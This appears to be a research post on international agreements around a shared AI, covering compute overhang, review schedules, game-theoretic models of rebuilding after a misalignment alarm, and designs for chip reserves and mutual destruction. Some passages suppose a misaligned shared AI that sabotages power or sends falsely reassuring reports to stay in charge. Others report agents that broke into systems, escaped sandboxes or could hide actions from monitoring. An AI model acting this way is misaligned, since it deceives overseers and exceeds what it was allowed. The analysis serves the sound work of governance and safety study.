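The shared AI meant to replace the race may need more chips every year. If the agreement failed, each state could seize the chips on its territory. If those chips can run other models, the compute overhang would therefore grow with the shared AI.

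Tom Davidson made this argument against Plan A in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* (July 2026). Plan A would hold back software progress from about 2030 while letting compute grow, because its designers think running bigger models is a safer way to gain capability than inventing less familiar ones. Davidson compares the accumulating chips to dry tinder that a city piles up while it holds off a fire.

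1. Plan A's compute grows about fivefold a year (0.7 of a factor of ten), so it grows roughly 100-fold between 2030 and 2033.
2. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster.
3. A hundredfold increase is two tenfold increases, so the explosion would be 5 × 5 = 25 times faster.

An explosion that would have taken a year would take about two weeks. By 2040 compute would have grown another hundredfold, the speed-up would be about 600-fold, and the same explosion would take less than a day. Davidson adds that companies under Plan A publish new algorithms even when the authorities ban their use, so a cheat could start using several years' worth of banned algorithms at once. He also doubts that governments would carry out the plan's main safeguard, mutually assured compute destruction, in which each side can wreck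 the other's data centres.

The result is sensitive to the growth rate and to how much extra compute speeds up the work. Gan's square-root rule gives a tenfold speed-up for the same hundredfold increase in compute. The table applies both rules to three years of growth at different rates.

| Yearly growth in compute | Growth over three years | Speed-up if tenfold compute gives fivefold speed | Speed-up on the square-root rule |
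|---|---|---|---|
| About 5× (Plan A) | About 100× | 25× | 10× |
| 4× (Gan) | 64× | 18× | 8× |
| 3× (world stock in 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate) | 27× | 10× | 5× |
| 2.25× (forecast for 2025–2027) | 11× | 5.5× | 3.4× |

The last rate comes from the *Compute Forecast* that the AI Futures Project wrote for *AI 2027*. Growth could also slow as projects get bigger. Epoch AI estimates that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to lead times, though this applies to single developers, not the world's stock. Even the smallest figure in the table would shorten a one-year explosion to about three and a half months.

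There may be no intelligence explosion to speed up. Ramez Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), calculates from current data that the feedback from AI improving AI would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. By contrast, Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), reports that several forecasters have shortened their timelines, and he sees a substantial chance that AI will fully automate AI research in 2027. Naam's doubt doesn't entirely answer Davidson, who thinks an overhang is worst if a shortage of compute would otherwise have prevented an explosion, because the agreement would then have supplied the missing compute.

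A more direct objection is that extra chips can't speed up everything. One reader of *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* on the forum LessWrong pointed out that a week-long experiment takes a week however many chips the researchers own. Another argued that models learn new skills mainly through retraining, which is much slower than generating ideas and would slow down the rest. These delays make "two weeks" look like a lower limit, but they are less reassuring if the other side needs 24 weeks to respond.

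Davidson leans towards the opposite policy, at least at first, in which governments freeze the building of chips and data centres and let software improve slowly. He admits that software leaks to covert projects more easily than hardware does, but a government that starts with few chips can add more later, while it will be very reluctant to destroy thousands of data centres it has already built. The same reasoning favours starting a shared AI settlement with a low cap on chips.

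### A review schedule

The parties need to recalculate the margin early enough to act on the result. Gan's example sets a review every six months, and Gan suggests that a long agreement should require faster detection as time passes. If the governments in that example needed three months to decide and respond, inspectors would have to be able to find a secret project within 9 months at the start, within 5.6 months after one year and within 2.7 months after two years. The schedule below builds on that idea, but nobody has tried it.

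1. **Before signing.** The parties agree on a formula for the margin, based on the cautious version of the timely-response rule. Later arguments can then be about the inputs.
2. **Every six months, or sooner.** A joint team recalculates the margin from the declared chips, the best published training methods and an estimate of hidden chips. It should use the pessimistic end of that last estimate, since in *Additional research for Plan A* the Plan A team admits that its own members had different intuitions about covert projects. The team should do the work without the shared AI.
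3. **Every year.** Inspectors hunt for a practice project that a neutral team has hidden, and the parties time the search. Every few years they also hold the rebuilding exercise for newcomers.
4. **At the end of each review.** The team works out when the margin would reach zero at the fastest recent rate of decline, and holds the next review before half that time has passed. In the example with 100,000 sealed chips, the margin would last seven months, so the next review would come within three and a half.
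5. **Whenever the margin falls below an agreed reserve.** Measures that the parties settled at signing take effect automatically, such as moving chips out of working data centres, adding inspectors or giving the joint commission power to respond without a cabinet vote.

The measures are automatic because a review could otherwise start the crisis it is meant to prevent. If a review finds that the margin has nearly gone, both governments learn that a secret project would now probably succeed, and each knows that the other has learned it. Without automatic measures, they might then have to negotiate a remedy for a year.

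Some changes should bring a review forward:

- Someone publishes a method that halves the cost of training, or a public model catches up with the national systems that the parties dismantled.
- The world's stock of chips grows but the tolerated discrepancy stays at a fixed percentage, so each state can hide more.
- Inspectors take longer to find the practice project, or one side starts postponing visits.
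- The shared AI takes over more of the inspection work, so that a misalignment alarm would discredit more of the monitoring.
- More countries or companies acquire enough chips to rebuild on their own, so that a margin calculated for two states no longer covers the likeliest cheat.
- A smaller lead becomes decisive, for instance because armed forces come to depend on systems that a slightly better AI could disable. In Gan's example of two equal countries, cutting the decisive lead from 12 months to 9 brings the end of the agreement forward from month 12.4 to month 5.7, with no change in anybody's chips.

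## Testing whether a misalignment alarm would start a race

The safety margin shows whether a rebuilding project could succeed before the other side responded, but not whether two governments that would both rather keep their agreement might start rebuilding anyway because each fears that the other will. Schelling (1958) studied a version of this problem in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*. He asked whether a temptation too small to cause a war by itself could grow large enough to cause one as each side worried about the other's worries.

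### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

The paper became a chapter of Schelling's book *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980). The chapter opens with a householder who takes a gun downstairs to investigate a noise and meets a burglar who also has a gun. Both would like the burglar to leave. But each may fire first in self-defence, because he thinks that the other is about to shoot or that the other expects to be shot.

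Schelling found that these suspicions don't feed on each other between two calculating players. He gave each side a known chance of attacking for no good reason, such as madness or a mistake. In his example, peace is worth 1, attacking an unprepared enemy 0.5, being caught unprepared −0.5, and a simultaneous attack 0. Each side can then tolerate up to a 50% chance that the other will attack for no good reason. If the chance is below 50% on both sides, nobody chooses to attack. If either side's chance rises above 50%, both attack at once. Such a crisis could therefore look calm while doubts grew, until both sides suddenly attacked.

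The spiral returns if people act out of nervousness, or if calm governments rely on imperfect warning systems. A radar crew can miss a bomber by taking it for a seagull, or take a seagull for a bomber, and with the same equipment it can reduce one error only by increasing the other. A government that grows more afraid of attack will accept weaker evidence of one, which makes it more likely to attack by mistake. Its rival sees this and lowers its own standard of evidence. Schelling noted that both would be safer with less sensitive systems, but that neither could easily check that the other was keeping such a bargain, because it would depend on how the other side meant to read its instruments in an emergency.

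On day 4 of the hypothetical crisis, Southland's intelligence service learned that forty engineers had stopped turning up to work. It might have ignored this in an ordinary year, but after an alarm it would be more likely to interpret their absence as the start of a rebuilding programme.

### Getting ready and attacking in 1914

Preparation can also be a threat in itself. In extracts from his later book *Arms and Influence*, collected in Isegoria's *The worst military confrontation* (2026), Schelling describes how the European powers planned to move their armies to the frontier by railway. The steps that prepared a country for war were the same ones that would launch it, so its enemies couldn't tell preparation from attack. The timetables were also hard to interrupt. Russia could mobilise against Austria alone without threatening Germany, but it couldn't then switch to full mobilisation,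 so it would be exposed if Germany attacked. Full mobilisation would protect Russia but might provoke Germany to mobilise too.

Historians now doubt that the timetables caused the war. Gavin, in *Crisis Instability and Preemption*, points out that Europe had come through dangerous crises in 1905, 1908, 1911 and 1912–13 with much the same railways, and he attributes the war to political rivalries. He still thinks the speed of mobilisation left diplomats too little time, and that Europe had few institutions through which governments could explain themselves. He also describes an account in which German leaders expected French and Russian railway building to wipe out their lead within a few years, which made war in 1914 look better than war later.

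Mistaken beliefs about the advantage of moving first can also do harm. Van Evera (1984) argued that machine guns, barbed wire and railways had given defenders a large and growing advantage by 1914, but that Europeans increasingly believed attackers had the advantage and wars would be short. In an AI crisis, a government that overestimated how quickly a rebuilt model would improve could also overestimate the advantage of moving first.

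A crisis over AI is harder to interpret than one over railways because AI is harder to observe. Gavin says of cyber weapons that everyone could see a railway and count its trains, whereas software is easy to hide and hard to measure before somebody uses it. The precautions in the hypothetical crisis were as ambiguous as mobilisation, and a rival might see only some of them.

### A game of waiting or rebuilding

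A small game lets us calculate how much doubt a settlement could survive, using numbers invented for illustration. After an alarm, Northland and Southland each decide whether to wait or rebuild, without knowing the other's choice. The table below gives Northland's outcomes, and Southland's are the same with the roles reversed.

| | Southland waits | Southland rebuilds |
|---|---|---|
| **Northland waits** | 10 | s |
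| **Northland rebuilds** | 8 | 4 |

If both states wait, they keep the benefits of the shared AI and of peace between them. A state that rebuilds alone gets a lead, but it pays for the work and wrecks the agreement, so this outcome is worth only 8 to it. If both rebuild, they spend heavily, cut corners on safety and lose the agreement. The last value, s, is the payoff to a state that waits while its rival rebuilds. It depends on how fast rebuilding is and what a rebuilt system can do. If rebuilding takes a year and the waiting state can see it, that state has time to respond, and s might be 3. If rebuilding takes a few weeks and produces a decisive lead, s might be 0.

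In Gan's model, each government did best by cheating alone. The two governments here would both prefer that nobody rebuilt, so the only reason for either to rebuild is fear that the other will. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag if both stay at their posts, though either may leave to chase a hare.

Let p be the chance, in Northland's view, that Southland waits. Waiting is better for Northland if

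10p + s(1 − p) > 8p + 4(1 − p), which simplifies to p > (4 − s) ÷ (6 − s).

When s is 3, Northland should wait if it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that Southland will wait. When s is 0, that chance must be more than two in three. A rule in a footnote by Schelling gives the same result by comparing the losses from the two possible mistakes. Northland loses 2 (10 − 8) if it rebuilds when Southland would have waited, and 4 − s if it waits when Southland rebuilds.

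At s = 2 the two mistakes are equally bad and the threshold is one half. A government that has no idea what its rival will do, and so treats both choices as equally likely, should wait if s is above 2 and rebuild if it is below. Both governments could still wait safely at s = 0, but only if each was confident that the other would wait. The conditions for deterrence in the nuclear debate, such as forces that survive an attack, would help mainly by raising s.

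### How small doubts spread

The analysis so far assumes that both governments know each other's payoffs. In *Arms Races and Negotiations*, Baliga and Sjöström (2004) analysed a similar choice in which each government knows its own cost of arming but can only guess its rival's. They found that a race can be certain even if almost no government wants one.

In their model, arming costs a government c, being the only one armed is worth µ, and being the only one unarmed costs d. If the rival arms with probability q, a government arms when

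c < (1 − q)µ + qd.

Suppose that a government's cost is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 9, that d is 10, and that µ is 0.1. About 1% of governments have a cost below 0.1 and would arm whatever their rivals did. A government with a cost of 0.2 would not arm if it were sure that its rival wouldn't, but a 1% chance of facing one of those governments is enough to make it arm. That gives governments with slightly higher costs more reason to arm, and so on. After n rounds of this reasoning, every government with a cost below 1.1ⁿ − 1 arms. By the 25th round that includes all of them, although 99% would have preferred that nobody armed.

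The doubts stop spreading if few enough governments have low costs. If only 5% of governments had costs between 0 and 5, spread evenly, and the rest had higher costs, one possible outcome would be that only about one government in 900 armed. Baliga and Sjöström also show that the doubts cannot spread if both sides know one government's preferences. Two states that had run a system together for years might know each other that well. But a misalignment alarm would be new to both, and neither would know how much it had frightened the other.

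Talks can make an arms race less likely even when nothing forces governments to tell the truth. Baliga and Sjöström describe an equilibrium in which governments first send each other a conciliatory or an aggressive message. Governments with the highest costs of arming send the conciliatory message and mean it. Those with the lowest costs also send it, but intend to arm. Those in between, which mainly want to match their rival, send the aggressive message. When both governments send the aggressive message, both are reassured, because a government determined to arm would have pretended to be friendly. If governments determined to arm are rare, the chance of an arms race in this equilibrium is almost zero, whereas without the messages an arms race is certain.

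The talks work by revealing what each government wants, which limits what they can do after an alarm. Baliga and Sjöström say that talk can't solve a problem caused by a faulty warning system, and that it doesn't help when the advantage of moving first is large.

Their model also treats each government's cost as independent of its rival's, whereas a misalignment alarm affects both states at once. They mention earlier work on that case by Carlsson and van Damme, in which the players get slightly different readings of the same facts. Under certain conditions, each player then makes the choice that would be safer if the other were equally likely to choose either option. In the alarm game, this means that each state rebuilds if its own estimate of s is below 2, even if both would have been happy to wait.

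### If the alarm might be true

None of these models includes a danger from the thing the two sides share. Suppose there is a chance a that the alarm is true, and that a misaligned AI would do harm H if neither state had an independent system to oppose it. The expected harm is h = a × H, and both waiting is now worth 10 − h. Assume for now that one rebuilt AI on either side would be enough to prevent the harm. Waiting then pays only if

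p > (4 − s) ÷ (6 − s − h).

| Expected harm of leaving the AI unopposed | Slow rebuilding (s = 3) | Middle case (s = 2) | Fast rebuilding (s = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 50% | 67% |
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 80% |
| 1.5 | 67% | 80% | 89% |
| 2 or more | Never wait | Never wait | Never wait |

The percentages show how sure a state must be that its rival will wait. Once the expected harm, h, exceeds 2, rebuilding is better whatever the rival does, because 10 − h is then less than 8. Reassurance no longer helps, because a state would rebuild even if it were certain its rival would wait.

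This doesn't require much belief in the alarm. If a misaligned AI would do 20 points of harm, twice the value of the whole settlement, a 10% chance that the alarm is true makes the expected harm 2 points. If it would do 100 points of harm, a 2% chance is enough. Governments that followed this rule would usually be rebuilding in response to false alarms.

When the expected harm is between 2 and 6, the states are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each rebuilds although both would be better off if both waited. Above 6, both rebuilding (worth 4 to each) is better than both waiting, so a treaty that stopped them would do harm. In either range, the designer has to pace the rebuilding so that neither side must skip safety tests to keep up. If an orderly rebuilding were worth 7 to each side instead of 4, both would prefer it to waiting once the expected harm passed 3.

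The threshold of 2 assumes that rebuilding removes all the harm. If it removed only half, the threshold would be 4. If the old model had the same fault as the shared AI, rebuilding would remove very little. A model trained in a hurry could be dangerous too. The game also offers only two choices, but a government could take the shared AI off the most sensitive work or load an old model just for a second opinion.

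An alarm about cheating changes p but leaves h at zero. Suppose inspectors find signs that Southland has secretly started training a model, and nobody doubts the shared AI. The only danger to Northland is then Southland. If Northland believes that an innocent Southland would wait, it should wait too unless the chance that the evidence is sound exceeds 67% with slow rebuilding, or 33% with fast rebuilding. Southland can also respond to the alarm by opening the suspect building. If the inspectors find nothing, Northland no longer has a reason to rebuild. This would not settle a misalignment alarm, because opening a building in Southland would not show whether the shared AI was safe.

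On the other hand, a state worried about the shared AI may be glad if somebody builds an alternative. If Southland rebuilt slowly and openly and let Northland examine the result, waiting might be worth more than 4 to Northland. Each state would then prefer the other to do the work, so there would be a risk that neither did it. A misalignment alarm can also turn into a cheating alarm if one side thinks the other has exaggerated the evidence as an excuse to leave, as a few of Southland's engineers suspected on day 2.

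### Changing the assumptions

The symmetrical game leaves out several things that a real crisis would probably include, such as private evidence. If only Northland has seen the worrying test results, and its expected harm is above 2, it will rebuild whatever Southland does. Southland sees only a broken agreement, with no reason for it, so it rebuilds too. Private doubts that are too small to make a country rebuild on their own can also do so together. Suppose rebuilding is fast and Southland thinks there is a 25% chance that Northland has seen something that will make it rebuild. Southland should still wait, because it is 75% confident that Northland will wait and needs only 67%. It should also wait if its own tests suggest an expected harm of 1 but it fully trusts Northland. With both doubts together, it needs 80% confidence and has 75%, so it rebuilds.

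Evidence about AI incidents is already unevenly spread. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* reports that in 2026 the public learned of the main incidents only through independent research and disclosures by AI developers, the companies their agents had breached, and government evaluators. When OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, an AI company, California officials said the incident fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting.

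If the states can rebuild at different speeds, the result depends on the more vulnerable one. Suppose Northland would lose little by starting second (s = 3) but Southland would lose a lot (s = 0). Northland needs only 33% confidence that Southland will hold off, while Southland needs 67% confidence that Northland will. If Southland is only 50% confident, it will rebuild, and Northland, expecting this, will do the same. The slower state does not always need more confidence, though. If Southland would lose the race even by starting at once, so that both rebuilding was worth only 1 to it, its threshold would fall to 33%, because starting early would gain it little. The state most likely to move first is one that could keep up if it started today but not if it waited a month. A state about to lose its advantage in rebuilding speed might have a similar motive, as some accounts suggest Germany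 did in 1914.

With a third state, each state needs both of the others to wait. If rebuilding by either would be equally harmful and the two decide independently, each must be about 82% likely to wait when s is 0, because 0.82 × 0.82 is roughly 67%, and about 58% likely when s is 3. If the third state never dismantled its AI, the two partners are exposed to it whenever they have to switch off the shared AI for testing. The loss from this exposure has the same effect on the game as h. If it is more than 2 points, each partner will rebuild even if both expect the tests to clear the shared AI.

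Finally, the shared AI could interfere, for instance by cutting the electricity to one side's data centres. The affected state would probably blame its rival or take the interference as proof of misalignment, and either would make it more eager to rebuild. False reports might have a larger effect for less effort. If rebuilding is fast, the AI could start a race just by persuading each government that there was a one-in-three chance the other was rebuilding. However, a misaligned AI that wanted to stay in charge would gain more if both states waited. It might therefore send them reassuring reports about itself and each other, so calm based on its reports would be little evidence that the two states were safe.

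### How firms and governments reacted in 2026

In the second half of 2026, developers and governments had to respond to a series of real incidents, though these involved companies' own systems, not systems shared by rival states. OpenAI halted development in July after disclosing the attack on Hugging Face. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the company paused training in late September, hours after saying its agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites. OpenAI said it expected to have to pause again.

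OpenAI had paused training after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. Before restarting, it had teams of AI agents try to escape from their test environments, and it fixed the flaws they found. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October, and ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the pause lasted 11 days. Later in October, two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, reported weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's systems earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this.

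Governments mostly asked for information. In October Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to a live State Department website after a practice form failed to load. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that the White House's new Super Intelligence Force then said developers must disclose incidents immediately, and assigned a defence official to design a reporting process. Three federal agencies published voluntary practices for handling incidents. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that companies were still deciding how, when and what to report at the end of November. At about the same time the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for international agreement on four guardrails, including openness about incidents and checks by independent experts. In 10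 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he proposed a "Manchester Compact" on AI for Britain's presidency of the G20.

President Trump gave the clearest sign of how rivalry between states affects such decisions. In the week of OpenAI's second pause, he agreed with President Xi to share information on AI dangers. He then said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", and that people wanted to stop American progress because it was far ahead of China. He was talking about continuing an existing programme, so this is only indirect evidence about whether he would restart a dismantled one. But it suggests that a government may judge a safety warning partly by how acting on it would affect its lead.

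American evaluators would also struggle at present to reassure a foreign government. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported in November that the federal centre for testing AI had no permanent leader, had stopped publishing its research, and had recently been asked to report informally to the White House. A rival that could not see the centre's findings would have to guess what evidence Washington held.

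OpenAI's pauses show that a developer can respond to an alarm by stopping, even in a competitive industry, but they are weak evidence of how states would behave. OpenAI kept its weights, chips and staff throughout and could restart within days, so it lost little by waiting (in the game's terms, its s was high). It also works under governments that can punish a competitor for sabotage or theft, and falling behind would lose it customers but not its independence. An 11-day pause was probably too short to show whether competitors would have exploited a longer one.

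OpenAI also faced a different choice. Its alarm concerned systems it was still developing, and the cautious response was to stop. Two states that depended on a shared AI would have to keep using a system they distrusted, switch it off and do without, or start a new AI programme to replace it, and the last of these might be the cautious response.

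## Choosing what each side destroys, keeps or leaves exposed

How much a state would lose by waiting after a misalignment alarm depends largely on what the settlement left it with, which the parties can choose years in advance. They could slow rebuilding for everyone by destroying or capping the ingredients it requires. They could let each side keep an agreed reserve to fall back on if the deal ends. Or they could each put their computing capacity where the other can destroy it.

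Each design affects how long rebuilding takes, how evenly matched the two sides would be if both raced to rebuild, and how much a state would gain by starting first. Nobody has tried any of these designs with AI. They were also designed for a pause or a slowdown, so they need some adjustments for a shared AI.

### Making rebuilding slow

The most detailed design of this kind comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit whose leaders argue that superintelligence built with present methods would cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) contains a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would stop AI from becoming more capable until people knew how to make it safe, possibly for decades, but people could keep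 using existing models.

| Activity | Rule in the draft treaty |
|---|---|
| Training run above 10^24 operations | Banned |
| Training run between 10^22 and 10^24 operations | Needs approval and monitoring, and may use only approved methods |
| Training run below 10^22 operations | Unrestricted |
| More than 10^23 operations of further training on a model that predates the treaty | Banned |
| Connected cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents | Allowed only in monitored facilities |

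The ceiling is low, since DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with public weights, took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train. Few private individuals would reach the chip limit, because sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

The limits on chips and training reinforce each other. If chips run at 35% of their top speed, as in the earlier estimates, 16 of them need three weeks to do 10^22 operations and 5.7 years to do 10^24. Someone who stayed just under the chip limit to avoid inspection could therefore cheat only very slowly.

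To enforce the limits, the coalition would first have to find the world's existing AI chips, using sales records, mandatory reporting, electricity data, intelligence and whistleblowers. It would then track new chips from the factory. Inspectors would need regular physical access to the large clusters until engineers developed tamper-resistant devices that could show what a chip was doing. Under MIRI's proposal, if someone seemed to be cheating, inspectors could demand to see a site within 24 hours, and penalties would escalate from sanctions to cyberattacks and then to seizing or disabling hardware. A state that withdrew would have 12 months to help neutralise its own large clusters, and the others could still act against it afterwards if it raced.

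The treaty would also ban some research. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to train a model of a given quality falls about threefold each year. The lost model in the earlier example took 5 × 10^26 operations to train, 500 times the treaty's ceiling. Within six years at that rate, a state could train an equally good model without breaking the ceiling. A single invention can also match years of ordinary progress, as the transformer (the design behind most current language models) did. Scher and colleagues think a ban is enforceable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research, and inspectors could interview them.

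But a ban on research has a drawback that would matter after an alarm. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's scenario, one reader wanted to go further and stop researchers from sharing what they know. A co-author replied that this would probably make it harder for the public to judge how dangerous AI systems were. Two governments arguing over ambiguous test results would want many independent experts who could interpret them.

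The larger weakness is that these limits slow a state that cheats in secret much more than one that leaves openly. A state that left with a million declared chips could repeat the old training run in about 17 days and do one ten times larger in 165. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that keeping the chips may make breakout too quick. They say a country might need a decade or more to rebuild if the coalition scrapped both the chips and the factories that make them. They chose the milder version because it preserves existing uses of AI and is more politically feasible, and they rely on inspection and the will to enforce the treaty to compensate for the shorter breakout time.

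A proposal from September 2026, published shortly before a summit between Trump and Xi, starts from the breakout time instead, an idea its author took from the Iran deal. Negotiators would agree that a capable team must always be at least two to three years from a system that could improve itself unaided or help someone carry out a biological attack. They would then adjust the permitted models and chips to maintain that gap. The author expects the last fifth of the way to a dangerous system to take less time than the fifth before it, so a limit that looks comfortably below the danger line may leave very little time.

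Weights and chips can substitute for each other in this scheme. Allowing GPT-6 with a given number of chips might leave the same breakout time as allowing a somewhat weaker model with twice as many. If somebody leaked a method that made training 20% more efficient, the authority running the pause could order everyone to delete the strongest permitted model and return to the previous one. The author's instinct was to delete at least OpenAI's GPT-6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5.1.

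However, the author's own estimates imply that deletion alone can't achieve much. They put the leading companies one to two years from fully self-improving AI, and the best public models six to eight months behind those companies. Deleting every private model would set everyone back to the public ones, 18 to 32 months from fully self-improving AI at the current pace. Engineers who had already built the deleted models would get there faster, so any longer delay would have to come from limits on chips.

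A shared AI also needs chips to run on, so the two states could not scrap them all, but they might restrict what the chips can do. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, would like engineers to develop kits that limit existing chips to running models, he says in *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours podcast interview recorded in July 2026. A state that seized such chips could keep its hospitals running on an old model, but it couldn't train a new one unless it bypassed the kits, which it might well manage given months to work on them.

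### Why a small hidden project could matter more

Kokotajlo objects to halting development altogether because a slow covert project can still end up ahead if every open project has stopped. Governments that keep their open projects moving can adjust the speed to stay in front. For example, a state that hides 100,000 chips has 1% of the capacity of open projects elsewhere doing research on ten million, but it would have the most advanced programme in the world if nobody else were allowed to train a large model.

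Scher and colleagues, by contrast, stress that the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not only on their share of the total. By their argument, a small world stock is better, because the same unmonitored share would then amount to fewer chips.

Both points are right, but they support opposite choices. Kokotajlo's point hardly matters while the two states trust their shared AI, which may be far ahead of anything a hidden project could build. After a misalignment alarm, it applies in full.

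The AI Futures Project has seen something like this in role-playing exercises where people act as governments, companies and AIs. In three or four of about a hundred games, governments responded to an escaped AI by shutting down most of the world's data centres, while the United States, China or both secretly kept using a small number of smuggled chips. The games ran out of time before it was clear who came out ahead. Players' guesses are weak evidence of how governments would act, but nobody had scripted this outcome.

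Roughly two of the games also count against crude limits. In these, the United States and China capped the compute used for AI development without checking how companies used it, and the caps were so tight that safety research made little progress. A new American administration then lifted the caps and raced ahead, and misaligned AIs took over. A settlement that slows rebuilding should therefore include continued funding for safety research, or both states may be no better prepared for a race when the settlement ends.

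### Keeping matched reserves

MIRI wants its treaty to last until the danger has passed, but Plan A puts the chance that an international slowdown would collapse or seriously degrade in its first ten years at about 50%. If the risk were the same every year, this would be about 7% a year, 29% over five years and 75% over twenty. One Plan A author puts the chance that a covert project would overtake the deal, or force it to speed up, at around 20%, which makes collapse the larger risk. These estimates are judgements, but the recent history of arms control offers some support. Astral Codex Ten points to New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, which broke down over Ukraine in 2023 and expired in 2026.

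Under Plan A, the United States and China would ban rapid intelligence explosions and require companies to publish how they train their most advanced models, but not the weights. They would raise a shared ceiling on capability and let companies in other countries catch up. Each government would still regulate its own companies. One of the plan's authors, quoted in Axios' *First look* (2026), wants the final stretch to superintelligence to take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year". Its authors put the chance that governments will adopt something like this at 5–20%.

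Because Plan A lets compute grow, its collapse would leave the overhang that worries Davidson. The plan therefore calls for the rivals to destroy the data centres built after signing and fall back on cold storage, a much smaller stock of chips that each country has set aside. Schell similarly suggested that disarmed powers keep an agreed level of readiness to rearm.

The parties would have to agree on the size of the reserves and how to divide them. Plan A divides them roughly as the world's compute was divided before the deal, with 80% for the United States, 8% for China and 12% for everyone else. In the scenario, the working data centres are split 35%, 20% and 45% by 2040. The table shows the effect of three possible ratios if the reserves totalled a million H100-equivalents. The times are for repeating the training run of 5 × 10^26 operations without preparation.

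| Basis for the division (US : China : others) | American chips | Chinese chips | American training time | Chinese training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares before the deal (80 : 8 : 12) | 800,000 | 80,000 | 21 days | 207 days |
| Working shares in 2040 (35 : 20 : 45) | 350,000 | 200,000 | 47 days | 83 days |
| Equal for the two rivals (44 : 44 : 12) | 440,000 | 440,000 | 38 days | 38 days |

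Washington could defend the first ratio by arguing that nobody should gain from letting the deal fail. Beijing could answer that it would have kept its promises for years, only to finish six months behind in a race. Astral Codex Ten suggests that China would sign partly because it is losing the present race and would welcome an enforced tie. Under a return to pre-deal shares, a collapse would restore China's old disadvantage, which would give it a reason to keep the deal alive.

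The ratio of American to Chinese compute left after the destruction would also distort how each side treated evidence of cheating. Davidson, writing for Forethought, points out that destroying the new data centres would raise the American advantage in compute from about two to one to ten to one, so China would weaken itself by punishing an American violation. He doesn't add that Washington would gain relative to Beijing by acting on a Chinese violation, which would give Chinese leaders good reason to suspect any American claim that China had cheated.

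Davidson objects that Plan A shifts the balance too far toward China. By the time a deal failed, he argues, China would have caught up in algorithms and probably in chip technology, and it would keep both gains even if the data centres were destroyed. He thinks it would be very bad if China won the race that followed, and he would prefer a version of the plan that preserved more of the present balance. Kokotajlo replies that the United States stays ahead in compute throughout the scenario.

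Even if the parties never agree on a fair ratio, they could make the reserves safer by shrinking them. If the total were 100,000 chips instead of a million, every time in the table would be ten times longer. The shortest would be 207 days, which is longer than the 24 weeks (168 days) that a rival needed to detect, decide and respond in the middle case of the earlier example. The parties would still have to review this margin regularly. Smaller reserves would give both sides more warning, but the ratio would still determine who is favoured if they raced anyway.

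Small reserves wouldn't be enough to run a country's hospitals and power grids, though. One of Plan A's authors suggests that the reserves could include the weights of models designed to be safe at the expense of efficiency, along with large numbers of chips that have those weights built in and can run nothing else. Northland and Southland could each keep an old national model this way, tested and sealed by both countries. After an alarm, each would have a substitute within days without training a new model.

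With a reserve like this, a state that waited after an alarm would have an independent system to fall back on, so it would lose less if its rival moved first and would have less to fear from the shared AI. Northland would also gain almost nothing from its secret copy, because Southland would have a similar model in its own vault. But both states would openly hold weights that they could try to improve. The parties could adopt MIRI's limit of 10^23 operations on further training of old models, but it would be hard to enforce once inspections had stopped.

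Chips become obsolete, as MIRI notes, so a sealed reserve loses value compared with what third countries can buy. Replacing old chips with faster ones would shorten rebuilding times, but without replacements the reserves would gradually stop reassuring anyone. The reserves' locations are also known, so a state that could destroy its rival's warehouse in one raid would gain a great deal by striking first. Splitting each reserve among several smaller sites, each with both sides' seals, would make it harder to destroy without making the chips harder to count.

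### Leaving capacity exposed

The third design deters cheating by ensuring that each side can destroy what the other would use to cheat. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) had already proposed a version called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. They argued that data centres are relatively easy to sabotage, so a state that bid aggressively to dominate AI could expect its rivals to sabotage the project. Plan A's version, mutually assured compute destruction, would make this vulnerability part of the treaty.

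The proposal would combine two mechanisms. New chips would need regular encrypted messages from the rival government to keep working. If China stopped sending the messages, American chips would stop, and vice versa. Politicians may not trust a device that could be hacked, so the United States would also build its new data centres in Mongolia, within easy reach of Chinese forces, and China would build its own in Canada. If the deal collapsed, each side could send troops to seize the other's sites. The staff would probably destroy their equipment first to keep the chips from being captured.

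The location of the data centres is supposed to keep a collapse from turning into a world war. China would have to fire missiles at northern Virginia to destroy the data centres there, and the United States might well respond in kind. Data centres far from the rival would also be worth fighting over, because the owner might be able to defend them or the attacker might decide that destroying them was too much trouble.

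Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the plan treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient territory rather than as governments with their own interests. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that other countries would do just as well, and that a country with no AI industry might welcome the money and the leverage. But if the host could also destroy the chips, each rival would depend on a third government's judgement in a crisis.

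Davidson has three objections, which concern detection, speed and willingness.

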